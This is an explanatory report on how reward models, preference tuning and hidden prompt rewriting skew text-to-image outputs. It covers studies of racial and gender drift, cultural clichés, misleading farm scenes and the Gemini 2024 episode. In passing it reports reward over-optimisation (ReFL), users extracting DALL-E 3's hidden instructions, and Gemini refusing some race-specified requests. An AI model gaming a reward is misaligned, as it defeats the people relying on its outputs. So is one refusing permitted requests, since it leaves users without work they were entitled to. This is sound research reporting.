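Abdel Magid and colleagues used noise optimisation to find out which unstated details a reward model pushes pictures towards. They tested three image generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. Their software drew a picture, scored it, calculated which small change to the noise would raise the score, and repeated this for 100 rounds.

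To see whether race would change, they needed to start with pictures of people of different races, generated from prompts that mentioned neither race nor sex. Image models rarely produce such a varied set on their own, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce one. For each combination of four races, two sexes and 15 occupations, FLUX.1-dev first generated three reference pictures from a full description, such as "an Asian female doctor". A program then adjusted the noise so that the prompt "a doctor" would produce someone similar. This didn't always work, so the groups were unequal in size.

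The researchers then optimised each picture under the neutral prompt. To label the people before and after, they used CLIP to compare each picture with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose sitters had reported their own race and gender. After optimisation, 89.2% of non-White subjects were labelled White with HPS as the reward model, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Subjects who started out White overwhelmingly stayed White. Optimisation also changed more than 39% of the women into men with ImageReward, and more than 26% with CLIP.

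The researchers also reversed the procedure, lowering the score instead, to check whether any change to the unusual starting noise would bring back the model's usual White doctor. Non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward some people of other races became Black. So the direction of the reward matters, although the unusual starting points may still have made the changes larger.

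The percentages may not apply elsewhere for other reasons too. They describe people who started out non-White in specially constructed pictures, so they don't measure what share of a product's users would see a change. One-step models are also compressed versions of slower ones and have their own biases. And developers more often fine-tune a model than optimise the noise for every picture, and fine-tuning may have a weaker or stronger effect. In one test of fine-tuning with PickScore, Mannering and colleagues found a change in the same direction, with non-White faces commonly becoming White.

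Another problem is that the labels come from CLIP. They classify only a generated person's appearance, since that person has no identity. CLIP was also one of the reward models, and HPS and PickScore are built on it, so it may share some of the biases it is being used to measure. A check by human raters would have made the figures more convincing.

The change in sex can also go from men to women. Mannering and colleagues used HPS to optimise 300 pictures generated from prompts about faces, and 61 men became women while three women became men. Nearly everyone whose apparent age changed became younger. Their prompts asked for a face, whereas those used by Abdel Magid and colleagues asked for someone at work, so the same kind of feedback may favour women in portraits and men in workplace scenes.

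### More exposed skin

A prompt that states a person's sex still leaves out their clothes. In a second test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts for full-body photographs of men and women of six ethnicities, many doing something ordinary such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. They optimised the pictures and used a classifier to count how many became "not safe for work", a category that covers nudity and sexual content. They also measured what share of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

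PickScore had the largest effect. It raised the share of unsafe pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and the increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. PixArt-α with PickScore had the biggest rise of any pairing of image model and reward model, at 25 points. In some examples, people lost their clothes or took up sexualised poses during optimisation.

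Some of the settings, such as a beach, make bare skin more likely, but men and women appeared in the same settings. The classifier is less reliable than the measure of bare skin, because what counts as unsuitable varies between cultures and such classifiers may flag some bodies more readily than others. The measure of bare skin doesn't depend on what counts as unsuitable, and it shows the same difference between the sexes.

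PickScore's data came from volunteers who typed any prompts they liked and clicked on the images they preferred. This could plausibly explain the effect, but the audit didn't trace it to particular choices in the data.

### Scores that follow employment statistics

In the second half of the audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues examined the reward models' scores directly. They used three collections of matched pictures, which are roughly the same except for the people's race or gender. Each model scored the pictures against the same prompts, such as "A photo of a nurse". If the scores measured only quality, race and gender shouldn't predict them.

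The reward models scored men's and women's faces differently, most strongly when the prompt named an occupation. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences, an average of about 27 were occupations. The differences also correlated with US labour statistics, with men's faces tending to score higher for jobs that mostly men do and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. However, the models also scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, and the reverse did not happen.

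This is a likely cause of some stereotyped defaults. Reward models are supposed to check whether the picture matches the prompt, and they evidently score a man as a slightly better match for "handyman" than a woman. The effect was weaker in a collection whose pictures also showed uniforms and workplaces, apparently because the score depends less on sex when something like a tool belt already identifies the person's job.

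Race affected the rankings in a way that a better match to the prompt can't explain. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". If the reward models had only learned to associate White people with good qualities, the order should have reversed for bad ones. VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to check whether the picture shows the text, did fit this pattern, ranking pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

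Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that these rankings explain why optimisation turned people White. This explanation fits the results of raising the score but doesn't fully account for the results of lowering it, where the number of Black people grew even though Asian people ranked lowest. The matched pictures also differed in small ways, such as earrings or facial hair, which may explain some of the differences in score.

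### Why maximising a score reduces variety

Even a reward model that favours no group would reduce variety if developers optimised for it hard enough. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* for a model that can learn any distribution. If one picture of a doctor scores 10 and all the others score 9.9 or less, the model gets the highest average score by drawing the first picture every time. In the formula for tuning with a penalty, this happens as β approaches zero.

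Jena and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the training goal itself, whereas an earlier view blamed flaws in the reward model. Their proof supports this explanation for the loss of variety. But training can also produce pictures that score well and look bad, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation, and this happens only if the reward model is wrong about something. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. One of them, ReFL, achieved the highest ImageReward score on one set of test prompts, 1.29 against 0.85 for their own method. Human raters ranked ReFL fourth and their own method first. ReFL's pictures often had too much detail and a fine, noisy texture.

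An example from Jena and colleagues shows the loss of variety. They generated pictures for the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic" from six different starting noises. The original SDXL varied the pose and the background. After the model was tuned on PickScore, its pictures scored higher, but the pose and background no longer varied.

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. In a test by Fan and colleagues, a model tuned without it on the prompt "A green colored rabbit" drew unnatural shapes in over-saturated colours, and the penalty helped prevent this. But developers have to choose its strength before training, and Jena and colleagues found that the right value depends on the model. SDXL did well with a setting of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at 10 and did best at 0.1. Each trial took 32 hours of computing on an H100 chip.

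Developers can also apply only part of the change after training. Many store the tuning as a small set of additional weights, which they can multiply by a number between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues object to both methods because they restrain the model equally at every step of generation, while variety needs protection mainly in the early steps, which settle the layout.

Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, runs both models and mixes their predictions:

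prediction = γ(t) · original model + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned model

The weight γ is 1 when the picture is pure noise and falls to 0 by the end. The original model therefore sets the general layout, and the tuned model finishes the picture. The method needs no extra training, and users can change how quickly γ falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, it gave a better combination of score and variety than the other two methods. In a study with more than 1,500 votes, the 36 participants also found its pictures more varied and of higher quality than those of the fully tuned model.

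The researchers measured variety against the original model, so the method can recover only the variety that tuning removed. If nine out of ten doctors drawn by the original model were men, a perfect recovery would restore that proportion. The tuned model's preferences would remain for details that the model settles late, such as texture.

### Four roses

Feedback can also correct a wrong guess. Four Roses is a brand of whiskey, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to produce whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses". Fan and colleagues tuned the model on this prompt with ImageReward, which gave the whiskey pictures low scores. Afterwards, the model generated flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

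The generator probably drew whiskey when asked for four roses because those two words often accompany pictures of the brand in its training data. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because web captions don't show what someone who types those words is likely to want. People who compare pictures can judge that most users who ask for four roses want flowers, though some may want the whiskey.

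The researchers tuned the model on the same single prompt they tested, so the result doesn't show that feedback corrects such errors in general. They also tuned models on two larger sets of varied prompts. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with 104 prompts and from 0.13 to 0.58 with 183, while the aesthetic scores rose slightly. Since the training aimed to raise the ImageReward score, the increase is weak evidence that people would have preferred the new pictures. Fan and colleagues did ask eight people to judge pictures for the four simple prompts in their main experiment. These raters preferred the pictures from this kind of tuning to those from a simpler kind, in which the model learns from a fixed set of its own pictures weighted by their scores.

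The four roses were also an easy case, because anyone can tell a bottle from a flower. Human feedback can correct only the errors that raters notice and care about, and a rater who compares two pictures of a street in 1650 probably doesn't know which has the right buttons or window panes. The rater then picks the sharper or more attractive picture, and the reward model learns about such details only by accident.

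### Rewarding a varied set

Balance exists only across many pictures, so a reward model that sees one at a time can't encourage it. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Pinterest, designed a reward for a whole set. They had the model draw 16 pictures for each prompt, and a classifier sorted the people into four skin tones. The program then calculated how far the shares were from an even split:

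imbalance = √ Σ (share of each skin tone − 1/4)²

The imbalance is 0 when each tone has four pictures and about 0.87 when all 16 pictures have the same tone. The model received a higher reward for a lower imbalance. The training prompts were machine-written captions of pictures from Pinterest. The researchers had removed any captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

They also tuned the same model on ImageReward alone, and on a combination of rewards that included one for drawing all the objects in the prompt.

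| Reward used for tuning Stable Diffusion 2 | ImageReward score (higher is better) | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is more even) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone balance only | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| ImageReward, skin-tone balance and objects | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Tuning on human preferences alone made the skin tones less varied. The balance reward made them more varied but lowered the preference score. Combining the two kept most of the gains from both. But an imbalance of 0.499 is still far from even, and the scores depend on a classifier that may confuse skin tone with lighting.

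Balancing skin tone also doesn't guarantee variety in anything else. The model could have learned to draw 16 dentists who have four different skin tones but all smile the same way. Like an entropy score, the reward doesn't adjust to the prompt. If the prompt asked for medieval English kings, the reward would encourage the kind of false picture that people criticised Google's Gemini for in 2024.

### Aesthetic scoring and the "AI look"

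Many people recognise a generated picture by its glossy finish. In July 2025, Black Forest Labs released a version of its FLUX.1 model that it had developed with the company Krea to avoid this. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the announcement, says the model overcomes the "oversaturated 'AI look'". In a post that appears in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, the company also promises pictures without blown-out highlights.

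One explanation is that feedback combines the tastes of people who want different things. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) gives the example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Training on both sets of choices produces a compromise that satisfies neither user. Suppose the first user rates a fashion photograph 10, a minimalist drawing 2 and a glossy illustration 7, while the second rates them 2, 10 and 7. The averages are 6, 6 and 7. When a prompt doesn't mention a style, a model tuned on these averages will draw the glossy illustration for both users, although it is neither's favourite.

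Krea responded by choosing one taste. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes initial training that aims for broad coverage and later training that deliberately narrows the output to a more "opinionated" style. This replaces one default with another. Someone who shares Krea's taste will like the model's results better, but its output is no more varied.

The company took a different approach with its next family of models. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, and they partly blame filters that use aesthetic and quality scores. Such a filter may reject a blurred photograph, for example, even if the photographer wanted the blur. The remaining pictures would contain less blur, so a model trained on them would draw sharp pictures when the prompt doesn't mention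 focus.

Lee and colleagues use aesthetic filters only at higher resolutions and only to remove extremely poor pictures, and they don't show the model high-scoring pictures more often. They also exclude AI-generated images from the initial training, because they found that even a small share biased the model's output. Later stages do include preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

Krea also publishes a version of the model from before the final stages, which it calls "diverse and highly malleable". Krea attributes these qualities to the absence of distillation (compressing a model so that it needs fewer steps), not to the absence of preference tuning.

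These accounts come from companies with a product to promote. Strong guidance can also over-saturate pictures, and training on other models' pictures can pass on their style, but none of the accounts reports an experiment that separates the possible causes. The best controlled evidence is for faces. Mannering and colleagues changed only the tuning, and the faces became more attractive. They also partly removed the scores' bias towards attractiveness by estimating how much each score depended on it and subtracting that part. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the third version of HPS from 0.33 to 0.09.

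The correction works only for details that someone has already identified and can measure. The researchers trained their predictor on several public datasets labelled for attractiveness. Most of the other details raters vote on, such as the colour of the hospital wall, have no such dataset.

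## What does the system add to a prompt before drawing?

In many commercial products, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually making it much longer, before the image model receives it. This revision can settle the doctor's sex, clothes and surroundings before the starting noise has any effect.

### From two words to a beach at sunset

In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of prompts and their revisions. When they sent Google's Imagen 4 the prompt "a couple", the system turned it into a paragraph of about 120 words, in which a man and a woman embrace on a beach at sunset. He has short dark hair, a light blue linen shirt and khaki shorts. She has long brown hair and a white sundress. The paragraph also specifies the colours of the sky and the reflections in the wet sand.

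The user asked for none of these invented details. But the image model receives the beach and the sundress as instructions, so it is following its prompt correctly when it draws them.

Revision adds a second random draw to the process. If r stands for a possible revision, the chance of getting a particular picture is

p(image | prompt) = Σ p(r | prompt) · p(image | r)

with the sum taken over all the revisions the language model might write. Suppose an image model puts 5% of couples on a beach when it receives only the words "a couple". If the language model writes a beach into 60% of its revisions, and the image model always complies, the share of beaches rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 62%. A product can therefore have a default that its image model doesn't have, and better training pictures would not remove it.

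Developers revise prompts partly because image models trained on long captions handle long prompts better. Revision can also remove brands and the names of public figures, or vary people's race or sex. When Urman and colleagues sent DALL-E 3 the prompt "a family", for example, the revised prompt gave each of the five family members a different ethnic background.

### Who can see the rewritten text

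People who use these products through a website usually can't see the revised prompt. Programmers sometimes can, because some companies return it with the picture through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google for Imagen 4, when Urman and colleagues collected their data between January 2025 and April 2026. They had planned to include xAI, which also revises prompts, but around March 2026 its API began to return an empty field where the revised prompt had been.

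*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's Responses API still returns the revised prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". It also warns that a chatbot's own explanation of a picture doesn't establish what caused the result.

Programmers who can see the revised prompt may still be unable to control how it is revised. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI suggested adding a sentence asking the system to use the prompt "AS-IS", but warned that this might not work. GPT-Image-1.5 gives programmers more control by letting them choose the language model that rewrites the prompt.

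### Everyday scenes in 31 settings

Urman and colleagues built a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW to find out whether revision treats some countries as more ordinary than others. They began with 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room" and "a lawyer", from 14 areas of life including housing, work, religion and policing. Each subject appears once in English with no place named, and 31 more times with a place added, in a language spoken there, such as Finnish for Finland or Italian for Switzerland. This makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. Native speakers checked the translations.

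The researchers sent every prompt to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. For GPT-Image-1.5, they chose GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, to rewrite the prompts. The rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 were all in English, but about half of those from GPT-Image-1.5 were in other languages, and the researchers machine-translated those.

Their first score borrows the linguistic idea of markedness. People treat one form as the default and mark departures from it, as when they say "female doctor" but rarely "male doctor". For each subject and place, the score is

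markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

A separate network turns each revised prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Here e₀ is the list for a subject with no place named, and e_c is the list for the same subject in a particular place. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means that naming the place did not change the revision's meaning. The researchers averaged the scores for each place.

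The United States had the lowest average on all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, from 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 on DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa had averages nearly as high. So when the user names no country, the language model tends to describe something close to what it describes for the United States.

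A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo may well differ from one in Chicago. Even a perfectly neutral system would score above 0, because two revisions of the same prompt would rarely match word for word. Translation may also add some distance, and the American and British prompts needed none. But translation can't explain the whole order, because Germany scored lower with German prompts than Australia and India did with English ones.

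### The same few words everywhere

The second score measures cultural flattening, in which a system describes many subjects in one place with the same narrow vocabulary. The researchers listed the words each revision added, leaving out place names and common filler. They gave each word a TF-IDF score, a standard measure that is high when a word is frequent in one group of texts and rare in the others. "Sphinx", for example, scores high for Egypt.

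prevalence = high-scoring words / all distinct words added for that place

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten top-scoring words / all prompts for that place

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

A word counts as high-scoring if it is in the top quarter of scores for that system.

Finland and Switzerland had the highest flattening scores. Finland reached 0.55 with Swedish prompts on GPT-Image-1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 on every system in German, French and Italian. In these Swiss and Nordic settings, between 77% and 96% of the revisions contained at least one of the ten top-scoring words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". For example, GPT-Image-1.5 revised "a lawyer in Finland" to place the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

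The added words are often clichés. For Egypt they included "pyramid", "sphinx" and "pharaonic", and for Mexico "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". DALL-E 3 turned "a person doing sports in Egypt" into a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. It added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to "an opposition politician in Australia". American clichés, such as "eagle" and "baseball", appeared in a smaller share of the revisions.

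The 77–96% figure covers any of ten words, so it doesn't mean that nearly every Finnish picture was supposed to contain snow. GPT-Image-1.5's ten words for Finland include "nordic" and "scandinavian", which aren't really caricatures, and "henkil", apparently an untranslated fragment of the Finnish word for "person".

The word lists are better evidence than the ranking, which also depends on how prevalence and spread are combined. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but an ordinary average lets one make up for the other. A place with a prevalence of 0.15 and a spread of 0.95 scores 0.55, while one with 0.35 and 0.65 scores 0.50. A geometric mean, which penalises imbalance, would give 0.38 and 0.48 and reverse their order. Finland and Switzerland rank high because of their spread, since only 15–22% of their added words were distinctive.

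DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China and 50% of those written in Russian about Russia, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. These refusals left few revised political prompts to study for the places where the revisions might differ most from the default.

### Giving the revised text to another image model

A pyramid in a picture of Egypt might come from the revised prompt or from the image model itself. To separate the two causes, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions to two image models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, keeping all other settings the same. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then described each picture, and the researchers counted the words in the descriptions.

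The prompts were all in English, for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, because the language of a prompt can itself change the picture. The table shows how often some words appeared in the descriptions of FLUX.2-dev's pictures.

| Word in the description | Place | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack", as in Union Jack | United Kingdom | 11.7% | 39.8% |
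| "Decker", as in double-decker | United Kingdom | 5.5% | 16.1% |
| "Rain" | United Kingdom | 0% | 8.8% |
| "Desert" | Australia | 0% | 14.3% |
| "Suburban" | United States | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| "Kurta", a long loose shirt | India | 7.8% | 16.7% |

SDXL Lightning showed the same pattern, with "Jack" rising from 1.8% to 17.9% for the United Kingdom. Since only the prompt had changed, the revision caused these increases. They are large, but even with revision, about 60% of the British scenes had no Union Jack in their descriptions.

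India was a partial exception. Even before revision, SDXL Lightning's pictures of India were further from the no-place pictures than its pictures of the other three countries were after revision. Revision did not change that distance by a statistically significant amount. Without revision, the image models already drew bindis (forehead decorations), dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. The revisions mainly added other clichés, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the revision would therefore change pictures of India less than pictures of Britain.

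The researchers later ran a smaller test on Switzerland to see whether their result depended on using English-speaking countries. They compared prompts in German, French and Italian with English prompts that ended "in Switzerland", and with revisions of those English prompts. Changing the language mostly added things to the pictures that had no obvious connection to Switzerland, such as billboards and stovetops, while the revisions added lederhosen and fondue.

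The test used revisions from one small language model, which the researchers chose partly for its price. A larger one might rely less on clichés or describe them in more detail. The experiment also can't show how many of the Union Jacks in GPT-Image-1.5's pictures come from revision, since nobody outside OpenAI can run that image model without the revision step. For the three commercial systems, the researchers could only compare word lists. On average, 33–46% of the words most distinctive of a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive in its revised prompts. The rest probably came from the image models or from the way Qwen2.5-VL describes pictures.

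### Cows on grass

Revision can also make a picture less accurate than the one the image model would have drawn from the original prompt. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* reported that DALL-E 3 had drawn dairy farms as green pasture in 94% of pictures, even when asked what most farms look like. The article was based on *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (2025), for which Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk generated 4,800 pictures from 48 prompts about dairy and pig farms, with and without a sentence asking the system not to revise the prompt.

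With revision, every picture for "A dairy farm" showed cows on pasture, and 99% of those for "A pig farm" showed pigs outdoors, although most farm animals in rich countries live indoors. When the extra sentence blocked revision, 60% of the dairy farms and 96% of the pig farms were entirely indoors. The cows now fed through metal barriers, and the pigs stood on concrete floors behind railings.

The 100 pictures came from separate requests, so the language model could have described "A dairy farm" differently each time, but it always described a pasture. The image model's own default was weaker, and for pigs it was strongly the opposite. In the formula for revision, almost all of the probability in p(r | prompt) was on descriptions of a pasture, so what the image model would have drawn from the original words hardly mattered.

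Asking for "a typical" farm didn't help while revision was on. Sheng and colleagues then asked for an image that "accurately represents the reality" of most farms, but cows still appeared on pasture in 94% of pictures and pigs outdoors in 91%. An account of a talk by Sheng, visst's *guest speaker sky sheng*, quotes one of the revisions. It includes Holstein cows on "lush green grass" and a large red barn with white trim, and it replaces the user's request for accuracy with a request for "a typical dairy farm landscape".

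The sentence meant to block revision worked less well on this prompt, which asked most directly for the truth, than on the others. The system still rewrote it, though more simply, and 77% of the dairy farm images and 81% of the pig farm images were still set outdoors.

For prompts that named a country, such as "A dairy farm in Germany", revision didn't always make the pictures less accurate. The table gives the share of these pictures with cows on pasture.

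| Country | With revision | Without revision | Real farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90–100% | 4% | Under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 90–100% | 6% | No current figure |
| New Zealand | 90–100% | 29% | 99% |

Stopping the language model from revising the prompt made the American pictures much more realistic but made those of New Zealand worse. With revision blocked, asking for "a typical" farm in New Zealand raised the share to 57%, which is still far too low. The language model evidently described the same kind of dairy farm for every country, which happens to be accurate for New Zealand. The image model alone at least put the countries in the correct order.

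It did something similar for pig farms. Without prompt revision, 95% of the pictures for the United States showed pigs indoors, compared with 84% for Spain and 76% for Australia. The real figures are 98–99%, about 95% and about 90%, respectively.

The pictures made without prompt revision were not fully realistic either. The animals were always clean and healthy, and the pigs had curly tails, although many farms remove them. The study recorded only whether animals were indoors or outdoors, so a densely packed pasture counted the same as a spacious one. GPT-4o assigned the initial labels, and Sheng checked all 4,800 and corrected 4.8%.

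Sheng and colleagues call the pastoral pictures disinformation, which they define as the deliberate spread of false information. Their experiment shows where the pasture came from, but not that anyone intended it. OpenAI hasn't published its full instructions for revising prompts, and the researchers acknowledge they can only speculate about the reason. They suggest the company may have judged ordinary farming practices too disturbing to show.

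Another explanation, which assumes less intent, is that a language model asked to add visual detail to "a dairy farm" writes what people usually write about dairy farms, and they mention green fields more often than feed barriers. The image model also learned from pictures, presumably including some taken inside barns. OpenAI's published test prompts probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because only six of the 93 that involve cattle put the animals in indoor pens, while 58 describe pastoral scenes.

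The news coverage came nearly two years after the study and was about a tool that ChatGPT no longer uses by default. Sheng and colleagues ran only one other test, a small pilot with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which mostly drew close-ups of one to three animals. We therefore can't tell from these results how ChatGPT draws farms now, though its current image tool also revises prompts.

### Trying to copy a picture

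A user who knows what the picture should look like can try to correct unwanted details by changing the prompt. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested how revising prompts affects these attempts. In December 2023, they showed each participant one of 15 target images, such as a piece of graphic design or a photograph of a building, and asked them to reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. Each was paid $4, and the best-performing fifth received an $8 bonus.

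The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with its usual revision by GPT-4, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. Participants didn't know which system they had or that it might rewrite their words. Excluding people who didn't complete the task properly left 1,893 participants. The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and used CLIP to measure their similarity to the target image.

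People who used DALL-E 3 without its usual prompt revision came closer to their targets than people who used DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 in CLIP similarity, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Prompt revision removed 58% of this advantage, according to a Microsoft Research summary cited by Popular AI. People whose prompts were revised therefore still did somewhat better than people who used DALL-E 2.

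The rest of the experiment suggests why revision did so much harm. Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 to find out how much of DALL-E 3's advantage came from the model itself. This produced only about half the gain. The other half came from how people changed their prompts once they saw what the better model could do. The DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group's and were more likely to build on their previous attempt.

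Hidden revision of prompts makes it harder for users to learn how their wording affects the picture. Suppose a user wants a photograph of a bare wooden table. The user types "a wooden table", and the language model adds a vase of flowers and morning light. The user then asks for a table with nothing on it, and the next revision moves the table into a rustic kitchen. Both the user's edit and the new revision changed the picture, but the user knows only about the edit. Adding more description may not help much if the language model keeps filling the remaining gaps.

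Revision may have done more harm than the experiment suggests. The hidden instruction reduced rewriting but didn't stop it, so the group with "unrevised" prompts had some revision too. The main results held when the researchers replaced CLIP with DreamSim, a measure of similarity that agrees more closely with human judgment. But the experiment tested DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 as they were in 2023, and a newer language model might be better at recognising when a prompt is already as detailed as the user wants.

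### When revision helps

Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment in the summer of 2025, with the same three systems but no target image. They asked 1,857 people to design a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels. This time, automatic revision slightly improved the results.

The evidence for this improvement is weaker than the evidence for the harm in the copying task. A language model judged the logos, choosing the better of two in nearly 21 million comparisons. People also judged about 19,000 pairs, but they often disagreed with one another, and for several briefs their agreement was close to chance. So the result shows that a language model chose logos slightly more often when another language model had expanded their prompts, and the people a logo is made for might choose differently.

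Still, it makes sense that revision would do less harm here, because a brief for a logo leaves most of the design open. An extra hill behind the pine tree may improve the logo and rarely makes it wrong. But when someone is copying a photograph, adding a hill that isn't in it is a mistake. Revision can also help image models with complicated instructions, as it did for GPT-Image-2.5 in the *GenOlympiad* tests.

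The request for a realistic dairy farm only partly fits either task. As with the photograph, the picture can get facts wrong. But someone who asks what most dairy farms look like probably doesn't know, so they have no reason to object to the grass.

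## Why did Gemini draw historically false images of people in 2024?

Hidden changes to a prompt can alter the people in a picture as well as the scenery, and developers began making them because their models drew a narrow range of people by default. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a study in which OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". A columnist for Daily Maverick (2024) kept getting images of a white teacher in charge of students of colour, who often sat on the floor.

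Correcting these defaults at their source means filtering billions of pictures and captions or retraining the model. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), adding a rule elsewhere in the image system costs far less, and companies typically do this after bad publicity.

### Words added to DALL-E 2 prompts

OpenAI introduced a rule of this kind in July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It applied when a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't publish the underlying percentages, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

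The announcement also didn't explain how the rule worked, but users soon found a way to reveal it. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished phrase "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK", apparently because the system had added that word to the end of the prompt. A similar request produced a sign that read "FEMALE". An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt was "underspecified", the system added a race and a gender, "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022).

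Those weights don't match the mix of people who do a given job in any particular country. About half the world's population is female, so under this rule about half of DALL-E 2's firefighters would be women.

### The instructions for DALL-E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, in which the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI responded by instructing ChatGPT, which already rewrote users' prompts for DALL-E 3, to describe a wider range of people whenever a prompt left this open.

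OpenAI scored several versions on how closely they followed its intended behaviour. The new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting step by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. The scores are useful only for comparing these versions with each other. OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, citing speed and user experience. It also warned that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, and reported that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to non-human things.

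Users got ChatGPT to print its instructions, which appear in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text, but different accounts got the same one. The instructions required ChatGPT to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person". Choices had to be "grounded in reality", but the only example was that people in one occupation shouldn't all have the same gender or race. The instructions exempted memes and the origins of fictional characters, but not historical events or periods.

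Another rule, meant to disguise references to real people, could make the problem worse. It required ChatGPT to write "public figure" instead of "king" and "religious figure" instead of "Pope", so the image model would not receive the words that indicated who belonged in the picture.

Other copies of the instructions, which users extracted and shared in late 2023, told ChatGPT to choose among ancestries with equal probability. Suppose a model following such a rule chooses one of six ancestries separately for each person. A group of four would then be all white only once in 1,296 times, whether the prompt was for four students or four signers of the Declaration of Independence.

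### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Bard chatbot at the start of February 2024, shortly before renaming it Gemini. The post that first drew wide attention was about requests with no historical setting. According to Schoon's *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation*, a user had asked for Australian, American, British and German women, and all four requests produced women with darker skin. Google's Jack Krawczyk replied that this wasn't incorrect, though it might not be what people expected.

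Other users tried historical prompts, and by 21 February they were posting pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. One user complained that asking for more historical accuracy made the results less accurate, according to Fortune (2024). Econlib's *An AI Bot Hallucinating about DEI* describes the four pictures Gemini returned for the prompt "Generate an image of a 1943 German soldier": a very young man, an Asian woman, a Black man and a female medic. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* reports that Gemini drew the crew of Apollo 11, three white men who flew to the moon in 1969, as a white man, a Black man and a woman.

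Gemini also refused some requests that specified race. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who got a picture of a Black and Hispanic female scientist but couldn't get one of a White scientist. Changing "White" to "Caucasian" or "European" didn't help.

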